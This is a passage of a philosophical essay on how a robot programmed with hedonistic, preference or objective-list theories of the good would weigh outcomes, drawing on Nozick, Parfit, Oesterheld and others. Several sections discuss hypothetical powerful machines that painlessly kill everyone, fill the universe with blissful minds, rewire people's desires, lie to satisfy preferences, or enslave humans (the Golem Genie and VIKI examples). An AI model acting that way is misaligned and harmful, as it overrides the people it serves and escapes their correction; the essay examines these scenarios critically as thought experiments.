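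Tomasik gives a reason for a high k. Some people say they would refuse even one second of torture in return for eternal bliss, while few would accept endless headaches and nausea for one second of bliss. He doesn't think the refusal should count as infinitely strong, since these people may be underrating the later pleasure, but he takes it as evidence for giving extra weight to severe suffering. Tomasik reports that the philosopher Toby Ord would accept a day of torture for ten years of happy life, a trade Tomasik would vehemently refuse. This disagreement may not be about k, since they could agree that units of pleasure and pain cancel one for one but disagree about how many units of pain a day of torture contains.

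Negative utilitarians count only suffering. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a very powerful machine with the goal of minimizing human suffering would, it seems, find a way to kill everyone painlessly. If there are no humans, there is no human suffering, and no other outcome can have less. A negative utilitarian could answer that no real act would end all human life without terrible suffering. That answer is reasonable for people because they lack the power to do it painlessly, but it is weaker for the machine that Muehlhauser and Helm describe.

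With a finite k, painless extinction scores lower than survival only if the future is pleasant enough. If k is 10, a future with five times as much pleasure as displeasure still scores below zero, so extinction scores higher. Even under the ordinary hedonistic formula, where k is 1, extinction scores higher if displeasure will outweigh pleasure.

### A painless death

The formula also assigns no value to death itself. Suppose the robot could kill Ada in her sleep without her feeling anything or anyone else being affected. Her death would cause no displeasure, so it would count against the act only because of the pleasure she would otherwise have had. Philosophers call this explanation of why death is bad the deprivation account. If she would have lived another twenty years at an average of +1 a day, sparing her scores about 7,300 and killing her scores 0.

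An action's score depends on how far ahead the user forecasts. If a user of Jeremy considered only the afternoon, killing Ada would score higher (0) than boring her (−1). A designer could prevent this by giving death a large negative score of its own, as Cloos did with −1000, but that would treat death as bad in itself, which hedonists deny.

A complete forecast removes that error but leaves two results that most people would regard as errors. If Ada's remaining years would contain more displeasure than pleasure, killing her counts as a benefit to her even if she wants to live. If her death made room for a new person who would be equally happy, the total would be unchanged. Tomasik notes that Peter Singer had a further objection to killing people, that it violates their preference to go on living. Hedonists can count that preference only through its effects on pleasure, and Singer has since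 moved towards Sidgwick's hedonism.

### Higher pleasures as a further input

Mill's ranking of pleasures by quality would require another column in Jeremy's table. To compare the quality of two pleasures, Mill would ask people who had experienced both which one they preferred. Smart suggests, as a rough analogy, that Mill multiplied pleasantness by other qualities of the experience. If push-pin has a pleasantness of 3 and a quality of 1, and poetry has a pleasantness of 2 and a quality of 2, then poetry scores 4 and push-pin scores 3. Bentham would ignore quality and choose push-pin by 3 to 2. In Smart's analogy, Moore added 1 to the pleasantness before multiplying, so that a state of mind could have value without being pleasant at all.

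Critics have long objected that ranking pleasures by quality is no longer hedonism. If two experiences are equally pleasant and one is better, something other than pleasantness makes it better. Multiplying pleasantness by quality also gives an odd result when an experience is unpleasant. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. But if Socrates's dissatisfaction puts his experience at −1, a quality of 5 makes it −5, so the higher quality makes his experience count as worse. Mill's judgment holds in this model only if Socrates's experience is still at least slightly pleasant overall.

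Smart doubted that counting anything besides the amount of pleasure and pain would often change what anyone should do. Bentham's followers can recommend poetry too, since it tends to lead to further pleasures, while a whisky habit tends to lead to headaches. As an exception, Smart imagined a man who does a full day's work and then spends his evenings electrically stimulating the pleasure centres of his brain, with no ill effects. A pure hedonist would have to call a society of such people satisfactory. Smart thought that we hesitate to call the man happy because the word partly expresses approval. The man would be contented once he started, but most of us, as we are now, don't want to become like him.

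### The experience machine

In 1974, a year after Smart published this example, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that supplies more than bare sensations. It would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. In the 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, you enter for life and forget that you have done so. Everyone else has the same option, so nobody needs you to stay outside. The argument against hedonism goes roughly as follows:

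1. If only pleasure and displeasure affect how well your life goes for you, a lifetime in the machine would be better for you than an ordinary life outside, because it would contain more pleasure.
2. Most people would refuse to enter, even when considering only their own good.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it is good in itself.
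5. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people, and hedonism is false.

Some hedonists reject the first step. They hold that the pleasure that counts is pleasure that something is the case, such as a mother's pleasure that her daughter got good grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account on which the mother has this pleasure only if her daughter really did get good grades, so the experience machine can't supply it. This would make the mother's pleasure harder for a robot to measure, because the robot would have to check the daughter's school report as well as the mother's state of mind.

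The fourth step needs the words "best explanation" because a majority's preference for something doesn't prove that it is valuable. Most people might value wealth for its own sake without wealth being good in itself. But for decades most of the dispute ended before reaching that step. Weijers lists 28 authors who stated or implied that the thought experiment was a knockdown refutation of hedonism or of every theory that makes welfare depend on mental states alone.

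### What the experiments found

The evidence supports the second step. When Weijers put Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Their reasons help Nozick less, because about a third of those who refused seemed to be ignoring the terms of the offer, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent such mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 study by Löhr in which these failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

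Felipe De Brigard's experiments, published in 2010, challenged the third step by reversing the choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger comes to your door, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 3 of 24 students chose reality. When it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, half the participants chose to stay in the machine. De Brigard concluded that people were showing status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as a possible influence.

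Reluctance to leave a familiar life may not be irrational, though. *Experience machine experiments*, a survey of individual differences, describes Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships. Weijers grants that this may have exaggerated the bias in De Brigard's results, but doubts that it fully explains them. He also objects that status quo bias favours the machine in the reversed scenario, so the result is no more neutral than Nozick's.

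Weijers therefore asked about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. Of about 80 students, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. In an earlier version, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris who had already split his time, compared with 45 of 93 for a Boris who had not, which suggests that his history made a difference.

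In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when a pill replaced the machine. But the pill changes how people feel without cutting them off from the world, so someone who cares about reality has less reason to refuse it.

These results weaken the claim that people refuse the machine simply because they value reality, but they don't show that people are hedonists. A consistent hedonist would always choose the more pleasant life for Boris, and about 45% of Weijers's students did not. Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that base welfare on mental states alone.

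*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) argues that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. That would explain why far more of De Brigard's participants preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco. To test the value of reality separately, Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version of the thought experiment in which a man named Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life. Seventy-three of them, over 90%, chose real life for him.

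Hedonists should be indifferent in this case, but the survey didn't offer indifference as an answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a severe flaw. But Rowland had asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. Hedonists could better reply that Boris gives up no pleasure by choosing reality, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism has reason to choose it, just in case. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that few people are certain that only pleasure matters, and weaker evidence about how much they value reality. A designer couldn't use either figure to decide how many points to award for reality.

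### The Golem Genie

People can choose whether to use Nozick's machine, but Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that people can't refuse. It announces that it will return in fifty years and that you must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories did exactly as it was told. It is powerful enough to use methods nobody expected, and it follows instructions literally, without applying common sense. They think a machine far better than humans at achieving its goals could resemble it in both respects.

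If you gave the genie hedonistic utilitarianism, they suggest, it would use all available resources to fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each living through the most pleasurable possible experience in an endless loop. They admit that no one can predict exactly what such a machine would do, and that its behaviour would depend on how someone had specified "pleasure". If pleasure meant the gloss that human brains add to sensations, the machine might rebuild our brains to add the maximum gloss to lying motionless on the ground. If it meant any reward signal, including a digital one, the machine might build trillions of tiny minds and run each one's signal up to the highest number it could hold. They conclude that our dislike of such worlds suggests that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. (They raise a parallel worry about machines that satisfy people's desires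 by rewriting them.)

The reward-signal case is a poor objection to hedonism because hedonists value pleasure that someone feels, and a high number in a circuit need not involve any feeling. If the minds in this case feel nothing, a hedonist would consider their universe worthless. The specification of pleasure was wrong, and a better one would rule out this outcome.

The tiny minds in bliss are different because, by stipulation, they really do feel the greatest possible pleasure. Intense pleasure may require a large and complicated brain, in which case the genie would build fewer and more interesting minds. But if small minds produce the most pleasure for the resources, the genie has applied hedonistic act utilitarianism correctly, and a more precise definition of pleasure would not change its plan.

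A hedonist can accept this conclusion and distrust our reaction against it. We imagine the endless loop as boring, but boredom is unpleasant, so the example excludes it. We also imagine losing everything familiar, and De Brigard would expect status quo bias in such a case. This reply is consistent, but it requires the hedonist to agree that replacing humanity would be right if it produced the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

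A reply that gives up less is that hedonism is only a theory of welfare and doesn't justify the genie's plan by itself. Justifying the plan also requires assuming that creating new happy minds adds to the total in the same way as making existing people happier, and that a gain to the new minds can compensate for the loss of the old ones. A hedonist could reject either assumption, but this is harder for act utilitarians who add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live.

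Hedonists also have a practical reason not to give the genie the instruction. They might be wrong about pleasure, or might have defined it badly, and the genie would never let them correct the mistake. That is a good argument against building such a machine, but it doesn't make the blissful universe worse by hedonism's own standard. Smart faced a similar conclusion when he considered replacing most human beings with a larger population of contented sheep. He said this could not become a live issue because even those who thought it desirable would never get their ideas adopted, but the genie could carry out such a plan without persuading anyone.

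## Getting what one wants as the good

Under hedonistic act utilitarianism, the robot should spend its free afternoon mending Ben's chair, which scored 1.5, rather than taking Ada on an outing, which scored 1.3. Suppose the forecasts behind those totals are right, but Ada and Ben both want the robot to take Ada out. Ben knows that he would enjoy the chair and might resent staying at home, but he still wants Ada to go because she hasn't left the house for a month. If the robot mends the chair, it will produce more pleasure but give neither of them what they want.

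On the preference view, a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of that person's preferences, so the robot should take Ada out. Because she and Ben agree, it doesn't need to know which of them cares more. (If they disagreed, it would have to compare the strengths of their preferences, which is a separate problem.)

In the technical sense used here, your preference is satisfied if and only if what you prefer is the case. You need not feel satisfied or even find out. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, repeats an example from the philosopher James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. The drugs would have given him a more pleasant state of mind, but on the preference view his life went better without them.

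In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood reports an argument for the view based on the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is good for you must be something you would find at least somewhat attractive if you were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things she will never find attractive. The view also explains why friendship and knowledge seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them. Economists had a more practical reason for adopting it. In 1920, A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of mind, but he could measure those only indirectly, through what people would pay for things they desired. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated preference satisfaction as welfare itself. A machine builder might do the same, because choices are easier to observe than feelings.

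### Which preferences count

A program that adds up satisfied preferences first needs a rule for which preferences to count. If a skier wants snow in the mountains only for her trip, and then cancels the trip, the snow does her no good. Most defenders of the preference view therefore count only what people want for its own sake, just as hedonists leave instrumental goods out of the total.

People also want things for their own sake out of ignorance. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual remedy is to count informed preferences, those he would have if he knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. Heathwood thinks this is unnecessary. Eating the pie satisfies one desire but frustrates many later ones, such as the desire not to feel sick, so the sum of his actual preferences already counts against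 eating it. This reply suits a machine that can predict those later frustrations, but a machine that recorded only what people asked for would still give him the pie.

The designer must also decide whether a preference has to be satisfied in fact or whether the person only has to believe that it is. Parfit supposes that he strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they deceive him and he never suspects it, he has suffered a serious loss if the facts count, but none if only his state of mind does. The choice matters more for a machine, because lying is often the easiest way to produce a belief. If belief were enough, the robot could satisfy Ben's wish for Ada to have her outing by falsely telling him that she'd had one. If the preference must be satisfied in fact, the robot has to check what is true as well as what the person believes, and it won't always be able to find out.

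If a satisfied preference counts even when the person never learns of it, preferences that have little to do with one's own life raise a difficulty. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If every satisfied preference counts, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. He considers counting only preferences about one's own life. An exile whose child dies in a distant avalanche would then be no worse off, but an exile whose children fail because he brought them up badly would be worse off, since he wanted to be a successful parent.

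This restriction could change what the robot should do. Suppose, on a common scale, that Ada wants her outing with a strength of 2, Ben wants his chair mended with a strength of 3, and Ben wants Ada to have her outing with a strength of 4. If all preferences count, the outing wins by 6 to 3. If only preferences about one's own life count, Ben's wish for Ada is excluded and the repair wins by 3 to 2. One reason to exclude it is what Tomasik calls double counting. Ada's outing enters the sum once through her and again through Ben, so a person with many well-wishers would count for more than a person with none.

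But the restriction also excludes too much. Heathwood points out that some fans want their team to win as intently as they want anything for themselves, and a win seems to benefit them. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* argues that the restriction may not even identify what is wrong with the odd cases. One of its examples is someone who wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. The restriction excludes this desire because it isn't about the person's own life. But a desire that the number of atoms in one's own body be prime is about one's own life, and it seems just as irrelevant to welfare. Heathwood's alternative is to count a satisfied preference only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. This excludes the cases of the stranger and the atoms but still counts the fans' preference. But it also implies that a spouse's secret affair does no harm to someone who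 never learns of it, which reverses the verdict on deception.

Preferences also change. In Heathwood's example, you want for years to go skydiving on your fortieth birthday, but become strongly averse to it as the day approaches. A program that added up all those years of wanting would conclude that you should jump. The philosopher R. M. Hare avoided this by counting a preference only if it is about the time at which the person has it. His rule ignores the wishes of the dead, such as the grandfather in Tomasik's example, who tells a single witness as he dies that he wants his fortune to go to his favourite grandson. It also ignores regret. If you would spend decades wishing you had jumped, perhaps you should have forced yourself to. One way to distinguish the two cases is that you wanted to jump only if you would still want to on the day, while the grandfather wanted his grandson to have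 the money regardless. A program could use that distinction only if it knew which preferences were conditional in this way, and people seldom say.

Some preferences are malicious. Parfit describes a man who, knowing all the alternatives, would most like to cause other people as much pain as he can without being detected. On the preference view, a life spent doing this is the best one for him. An act utilitarian also counts his victims' preferences, which will usually outweigh his. But if enough people want someone to suffer, their combined preferences could outweigh the victim's. If a victim's preference not to suffer has a strength of 1,000, and 2,000 spectators each want to watch with a strength of 1, the act utilitarian must conclude that the suffering should continue. A designer could exclude malicious preferences, but people do have them, so the exclusion would need some other justification.

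Weighing a preference against other people's preferences doesn't help when the preference is pointless but hurts nobody. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. If he knows that he could do useful mathematics and still prefers counting, the preference view implies that counting is better for him. Many philosophers think cases like these are decisive against defining the good by people's actual preferences, and Heathwood quotes Griffin calling the objection "overwhelming". Defenders can reply that a life may be good for the person who lives it and still be ugly or wasted by some other standard. That reply seems right about the grass-counter, who harms no one, but it is harder to accept about the torturer.

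Adaptive preferences are preferences people form because they can't get what they wanted. Suppose a woman's family never lets her study, and she eventually stops wanting to. She now has everything she wants, but she still seems unlucky. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke describes a case where the change seems to be for the better. A teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve, so her parents encourage her to take up painting. In both cases a satisfied desire replaced an unsatisfied one, so a program that recorded only present preferences would score the two cases alike. To tell them apart, it would need a history of how each preference arose and a judgment about which histories are acceptable.

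### Finding preferences in a physical world

All of these choices assume that someone can list the individuals and find out what each one prefers. In notes on a personal website, niplav (2023) complains that most formulations of preference utilitarianism leave it unclear where in the world preferences are located and how anyone could identify them. *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) had already proposed a mathematical answer.

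Oesterheld works with cellular automata, which are simple model worlds made of cells. Each cell is in one of a few states, and a fixed rule determines its next state. The rule does not refer to agents. A person in such a world would be a pattern of cells, much as a person in our world is an arrangement of particles. Oesterheld calls any pattern on a finite set of cells a structure, and he wants a formula that takes a structure and returns its preferences.

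If you came across a strange organism, you might put it in different surroundings and watch what it tended to bring about. Entropy, or disorder, would increase in all of them, but that would tell you nothing about what the organism wanted, because entropy increases almost everywhere. You would learn more from a result that few other things would produce. Oesterheld captures this reasoning with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence:

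P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is the fact that a structure exists at a particular time, and u is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history of the world. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximize u would have chosen to make that structure exist at that time. P(u), the prior, is how plausible u is as a goal before one looks at the structure. P(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

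Suppose the structure is a heater with a thermostat, and the only candidate goals are a warm room, a cold room and indifference, with priors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Someone who wanted warmth would choose this structure with probability 0.05, and someone with either of the other goals would choose it with probability 0.001. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.01, 0.0002 and 0.0006. Dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.93 for warmth, 0.02 for cold and 0.06 for indifference. The heater's welfare in a given history is the average of that history's utilities under the three goals, weighted by these probabilities. If a history with a warm room has utility +1 under the first goal, −1 under the second and 0 under the third, the heater's welfare in it is about 0.91.

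Oesterheld gets the total for the world by adding up the welfare of every structure at every moment. He doesn't need a list of agents or a threshold of consciousness or intelligence. A structure that doesn't seem to have a purpose should get a high probability of being indifferent, so it should make almost no difference to which history is best.

The prior determines which goal to ascribe when many fit. The heater's behaviour fits the goal of a warm room, but it fits even better the goal of producing exactly the clicks and currents that this heater produces. Every object fits a goal of that sort perfectly, so without a prior we would have to ascribe to every object the goal of doing whatever it does. Oesterheld suggests Solomonoff's prior, which gives a goal less weight the more symbols it takes to describe in a programming language. It penalizes contrived goals without excluding evil or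 banal ones. He admits that the choice of prior is ultimately subjective, so two programmers could observe the same behaviour from Ada and ascribe different preferences to her. P(s | u) is also open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about what a rational agent would choose. Assuming rationality also makes it harder to infer the preferences of people who act against their own wishes, such as smokers who are trying to quit.

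No program could compute the total exactly. There are infinitely many utility functions, and a world that goes on forever contains infinitely many structures, so the sum may have no finite value, or its value may depend on the order of addition. Oesterheld shows that one can sometimes still compare two histories by adding up the differences between them. Solomonoff's prior weighs goals by the length of the programs that describe them, so computing it would require knowing which programs ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Applying the formula to the real world would also require a complete description of the world, down to the particles.

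A machine could approximate the formula, but it would be hard to know whether the formula itself is acceptable. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison. Tomasik would rather frustrate the preferences of ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds, but nothing in the formula guarantees that weighting. The formula also counts every finite pattern separately, so the sum includes a person, the same person without her left thumb, and the same person together with her hat.

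### Whether preferences are the easiest good to formalise

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld argues that preferences suit a machine better than other candidates for the good. He doubts that anyone could define pleasure for arbitrary agents without relying on preferences. He also rejects thresholds of moral standing, such as personhood, because nobody has defined them rigorously and because two almost identical creatures on either side of a threshold would have very different standing. Preferences avoid this second problem because they can come in degrees.

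Oesterheld is probably right that goal-directed behaviour is easier to define than feeling, since one can describe it without solving the problem of consciousness. But his formula leaves two of its main parts unspecified, and both affect the answer. It also avoids deciding who matters only by counting everything, even thermostats. Defining pleasure as a reward signal would be just as simple, and his formula is open to the same doubt, since a structure can behave as if it wanted something without anyone being there to want it.

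His most interesting argument answers objections of the form "the machine would do X, and nobody wants that". If nobody wants X, he replies, a machine that satisfies preferences won't do it. It won't create a perfect world if people would hate living in one, and it will let people govern themselves if they want to, unless other preferences are more important. This is an advantage over hedonism, under which a machine might impose bliss on people who objected. The argument helps less when some people do want X, like the spectators in the earlier example. It also assumes that what people want stays fixed while the machine works.

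### Changing the person instead of the world

Parfit imagines offering to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you would wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he would supply you for life. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, provided you got the drug within an hour. Suppose each satisfied craving adds 10 points and your regret at being an addict subtracts 2. You would then gain 8 points a day, but few people would accept the offer.

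Parfit shows that the theory can't avoid this problem by ignoring desires that you would prefer not to have. Someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire for the agony to stop, but that desire surely counts. Parfit would instead count only global preferences, which concern your life as a whole or a large part of it, and these would lead you to turn down the drug. Heathwood objects that animals and people who live in the moment may have no global preferences, yet their lives are not worthless.

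Global preferences don't help if a machine can change those too. Zinke observes that a preference can be satisfied by changing either the world or the preference. She imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all your unsatisfied preferences and gives you the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, you will strongly want it to be even. Once everybody is connected to the machine, nobody has an unsatisfied preference. Muehlhauser and Helm think that, for a machine as powerful as their Golem Genie, it would probably be easier to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground than to build a utopia for them as they are. This is partly because people's preferences conflict, and partly because even one person's preferences can be inconsistent, so that no world could satisfy them all.

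Suppose Ben wants his chair mended, and this preference has a strength of 3. Mending the chair scores 3. But a robot could instead give him a preference for a broken chair, with a strength of 10, and leave the chair alone. That would satisfy the new preference and frustrate the old one, for a total of 10 minus 3, or 7. Ben may also want nobody to tamper with his preferences. Zinke answers that the robot can change that preference first, so that the rest of the work violates nothing. Her answer works only if a preference stops counting when it disappears. If Ben's earlier preferences still count, the robot has violated them, but it can make up for this by making the new preference stronger.

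Oesterheld's formula seems to have the same weakness. It counts Ben's preferences at every moment before the change, including any about what happens afterwards. But it also counts the rewired Ben's preferences at every later moment, and these may outweigh the earlier ones if he lives a long time.

One response is to count only prior preferences, those that exist before the machine acts. As an illustration, Zinke considers the principle that we should satisfy people's existing preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. This principle permits the parents to steer their daughter away from pop music, and it forbids the robot to rewire Ben if it could mend his chair instead. But it also permits changing preferences that conflict, as in Zinke's example of a couple who can afford only one honeymoon and disagree about whether to go to the sea or the mountains. Ada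 and Ben are in the same position when they want different tasks done and the robot has time for only one, and so is any large group of people who share limited resources.

A stricter rule would give an action no credit for satisfying preferences that the action itself creates. Rewiring would then get no credit, but teaching a child to read wouldn't either, if the benefit lies in the love of books that follows. Most of a child's preferences come from what other people do, so a machine that looked after children could hardly avoid creating new preferences in them.

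Zinke's deeper objection is that preference utilitarianism gives no reason to favour the preferences people already have. The obvious reasons involve autonomy, but the theory values only satisfied preferences. A defender could answer that a mended chair is good for Ben because he wants one, and that the match between his want and the world has no further value. On this reading, creating a want and then satisfying it makes nothing better. This is consistent, but it implies that creating a person whose every wish comes true is no gain, and few people who judge outcomes by total welfare would accept that.

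### What idealisation hides

Muehlhauser and Helm prefer to count idealised preferences, those a person would have under better conditions for forming them. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked men which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed, and those who didn't explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. If people know their own preferences this poorly, a machine should perhaps not rely on what they say they want. Muehlhauser and Helm point to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a machine act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

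This could block the rewriting of desires, since most people would presumably still reject it after learning more and thinking longer. But the machine would have to idealise the person as she was before it changed her desires. If it started from Ben's rewritten desires, he might reflect for years and still want a broken chair.

Satisfying a person's idealised desires can also fail to benefit them. Griffin says that you would do him no favour by giving him caviar now, even if a better-educated Griffin would love it. Some philosophers therefore ask what your ideal self would want for you as you are. Heathwood notes that your ideal self might despise you and wish you ill. Requiring the ideal self to be benevolent makes the account circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for you, which is what the account was supposed to define.

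Words like "better" and "wiser" also hide choices that the designer has to make. Tomasik warns that different ways of idealising a preference may give significantly different results. Someone who meditates for a year and then studies economics might end up with different values from someone who studies economics first. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves ask which procedure to use, whose values to put into it, and how far the results would converge. Claims about what a wiser person would want would also be hard to check. If the robot mends the chair and tells Ada that a wiser Ada would have wanted this, she can't ask her wiser self whether that is true.

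More information may not remove the troublesome preferences. The grass-counter already knows about mathematics, and the torturer knows what he is doing. Heathwood suspects that people who expect idealisation to solve this problem are unconsciously assuming that it removes desires for things that aren't good to have. Henry Sidgwick made that assumption openly. According to Parfit, he considered defining a person's good as what the person would want with complete foresight, which involves no judgment of value, but rejected this in favour of what the person would want if his desires were in harmony with reason. A designer who followed Sidgwick would have to tell the machine which things people have good reason to want, whether or not they want them.

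## Several goods at once, and doubt about which account is right

A designer who agreed with Sidgwick could list the things people have good reason to want. On the objective list view, several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A robot that followed this view would have a reason not to lie to Ben about Ada's outing, even if the lie made him happier and he never found out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as an advantage of recognising several goods.

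G. E. Moore combined a list of goods with the principle that the best act is the right one, a theory called ideal utilitarianism. He held in *Principia Ethica* that very many different things are good or bad in themselves, and that they need have nothing else in common. Some of his goods are not part of anyone's welfare. An objective list covers what is good for a person, whereas Moore wanted to know what makes a world better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a villain called John, whose health may be good for him even if it is a bad thing that he is healthy. A machine that counted goods that benefit nobody would be following a consequentialist theory, but not act utilitarianism in the strict sense.

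### Moore's isolation test

To find out whether something is good in itself, Moore imagines it existing "in absolute isolation" and judges whether its existence would still be good. To compare two goods, he imagines each alone. This should remove instrumental value. For example, a pile of money would be worthless in a universe that contained nothing else. Moore thought freedom also had no value of its own, though it may be necessary for anything very good.

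In 1912 Moore used a similar comparison against hedonism. He imagined one world that contains only pleasure and another that contains slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. A hedonist has to prefer the first world, which Moore found absurd.

Knowledge does worse on the test than one might expect. A universe consisting of one mind that knows a truth of arithmetic and takes no interest in it does not seem to contain much good. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his book, Moore concludes that knowledge has "little or no value by itself", but he thinks it adds a great deal to the value of other things. He imagines someone who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, all of it unreal. He judges a universe containing only this person to be greatly inferior to one where the scenery and people exist, partly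 just because the person's beliefs are false.

Moore's thought experiment anticipates Nozick's experience machine by 71 years and avoids some of its problems, because nobody has to leave a familiar life and Moore stipulates that the illusion is complete and permanent. But the better universe also contains extra people and scenery, which may be good in themselves. The reader has to set their value aside to judge how much the false beliefs matter.

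Suppose the universe contained only two friends, Ada and Ben, and their affection for each other, and neither needed the other's help. Moore would say that this universe still contained one of the greatest goods. A hedonist would reply that the pleasure they take in each other accounts for all of its value. To test this, we could compare it with a universe containing only two strangers who get exactly as much pleasure from warm baths. If the friends' universe still seems better, something other than pleasure must explain the difference.

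Isolation may also remove what makes something valuable. *A Distinction in Value* argues that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. For example, Ada might treasure a ring for its own sake because her grandmother wore it, but in a universe containing only the ring, no grandmother would ever have worn it.

The test resembles a controlled experiment because it holds everything fixed except the thing in question, but the result depends entirely on the judgment of the person running it. Moore says in an earlier chapter, *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, that whether virtues are good in themselves "must be settled by intuition alone". Smart's universe with one deluded sadist was in effect an isolation test, and he and Moore judged it differently. The test can correct people who have mistaken a means for an end, and agreement among people who began with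 different theories would be some evidence that they were right. But when careful people disagree, the test doesn't show who is mistaken.

### How far the lists disagree

Ross held that four things are good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. The American philosopher William Frankena published a list of eighteen entries in 1973. It runs from life and health to adventure and good reputation, and some entries cover several related goods.

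| Candidate | Moore | Ross | Frankena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Far below affection and beauty | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | Little or no value alone | Yes | Yes |
| Friendship and affection | Among the greatest goods | No separate entry | Yes |
| Enjoyment of beauty | Among the greatest goods | No separate entry | Yes |
| Virtue | At most far below affection and beauty | Yes, above any amount of pleasure | Yes |
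| Freedom | No value in itself | No separate entry | Yes |

All three give some place to pleasure and knowledge, but Moore and Ross disagree about what matters most. For Moore, affection and the enjoyment of beauty are the whole point of virtue. Ross thought that no amount of pleasure could outweigh any amount of virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first held that we ought to promote all innocent pleasures, including our own, but later denied that we have reason to promote our own.

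Frankena's list includes almost every philosopher's answer to what has intrinsic value, though it may seem incomplete to people who think that wildernesses or species do. Its breadth makes it a useful reminder of what a designer might forget, and a page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI researchers, reproduces it under the title *William Frankena's list of terminal values*. But people can easily agree that all eighteen things on the list matter when they don't have to say how much each one matters.

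### Defining each good

A program would need a definition of every good on its list. Suppose a designer defines friends as people who speak to each other at least once a week. The robot would count a salesman who phones Ada every week as her friend and leave out the old schoolfriend who visits every summer. If the designer lets the robot decide what friendship is, it might conclude that its chats with Ada qualify and stop taking her to see anyone else.

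In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that every moral principle faces this kind of difficulty. One of his examples is act utilitarianism, where the lies that are justified depend on how the machine interprets "happiness". If the designer imposes a strict interpretation, the machine will sometimes behave in ways that most people find mechanical and wrong. Adding exceptions doesn't solve this, because people disagree about the exceptions too. If the machine is free to interpret the word, it may find a reading that permits something appalling. Arvan's example is VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot*, which decides that protecting humans from harm requires enslaving them.

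Arvan's argument is a trilemma, because a designer could also let the machine learn what moral words mean from human behaviour. He thinks such a machine would copy our failings in ways nobody could predict.

Arvan objects to the idea of keeping some flexibility while forbidding VIKI's reading, because temporarily enslaving people might be right if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. Many readers will disagree, and he takes their disagreement to support his point that there is no agreed amount of freedom to give the machine.

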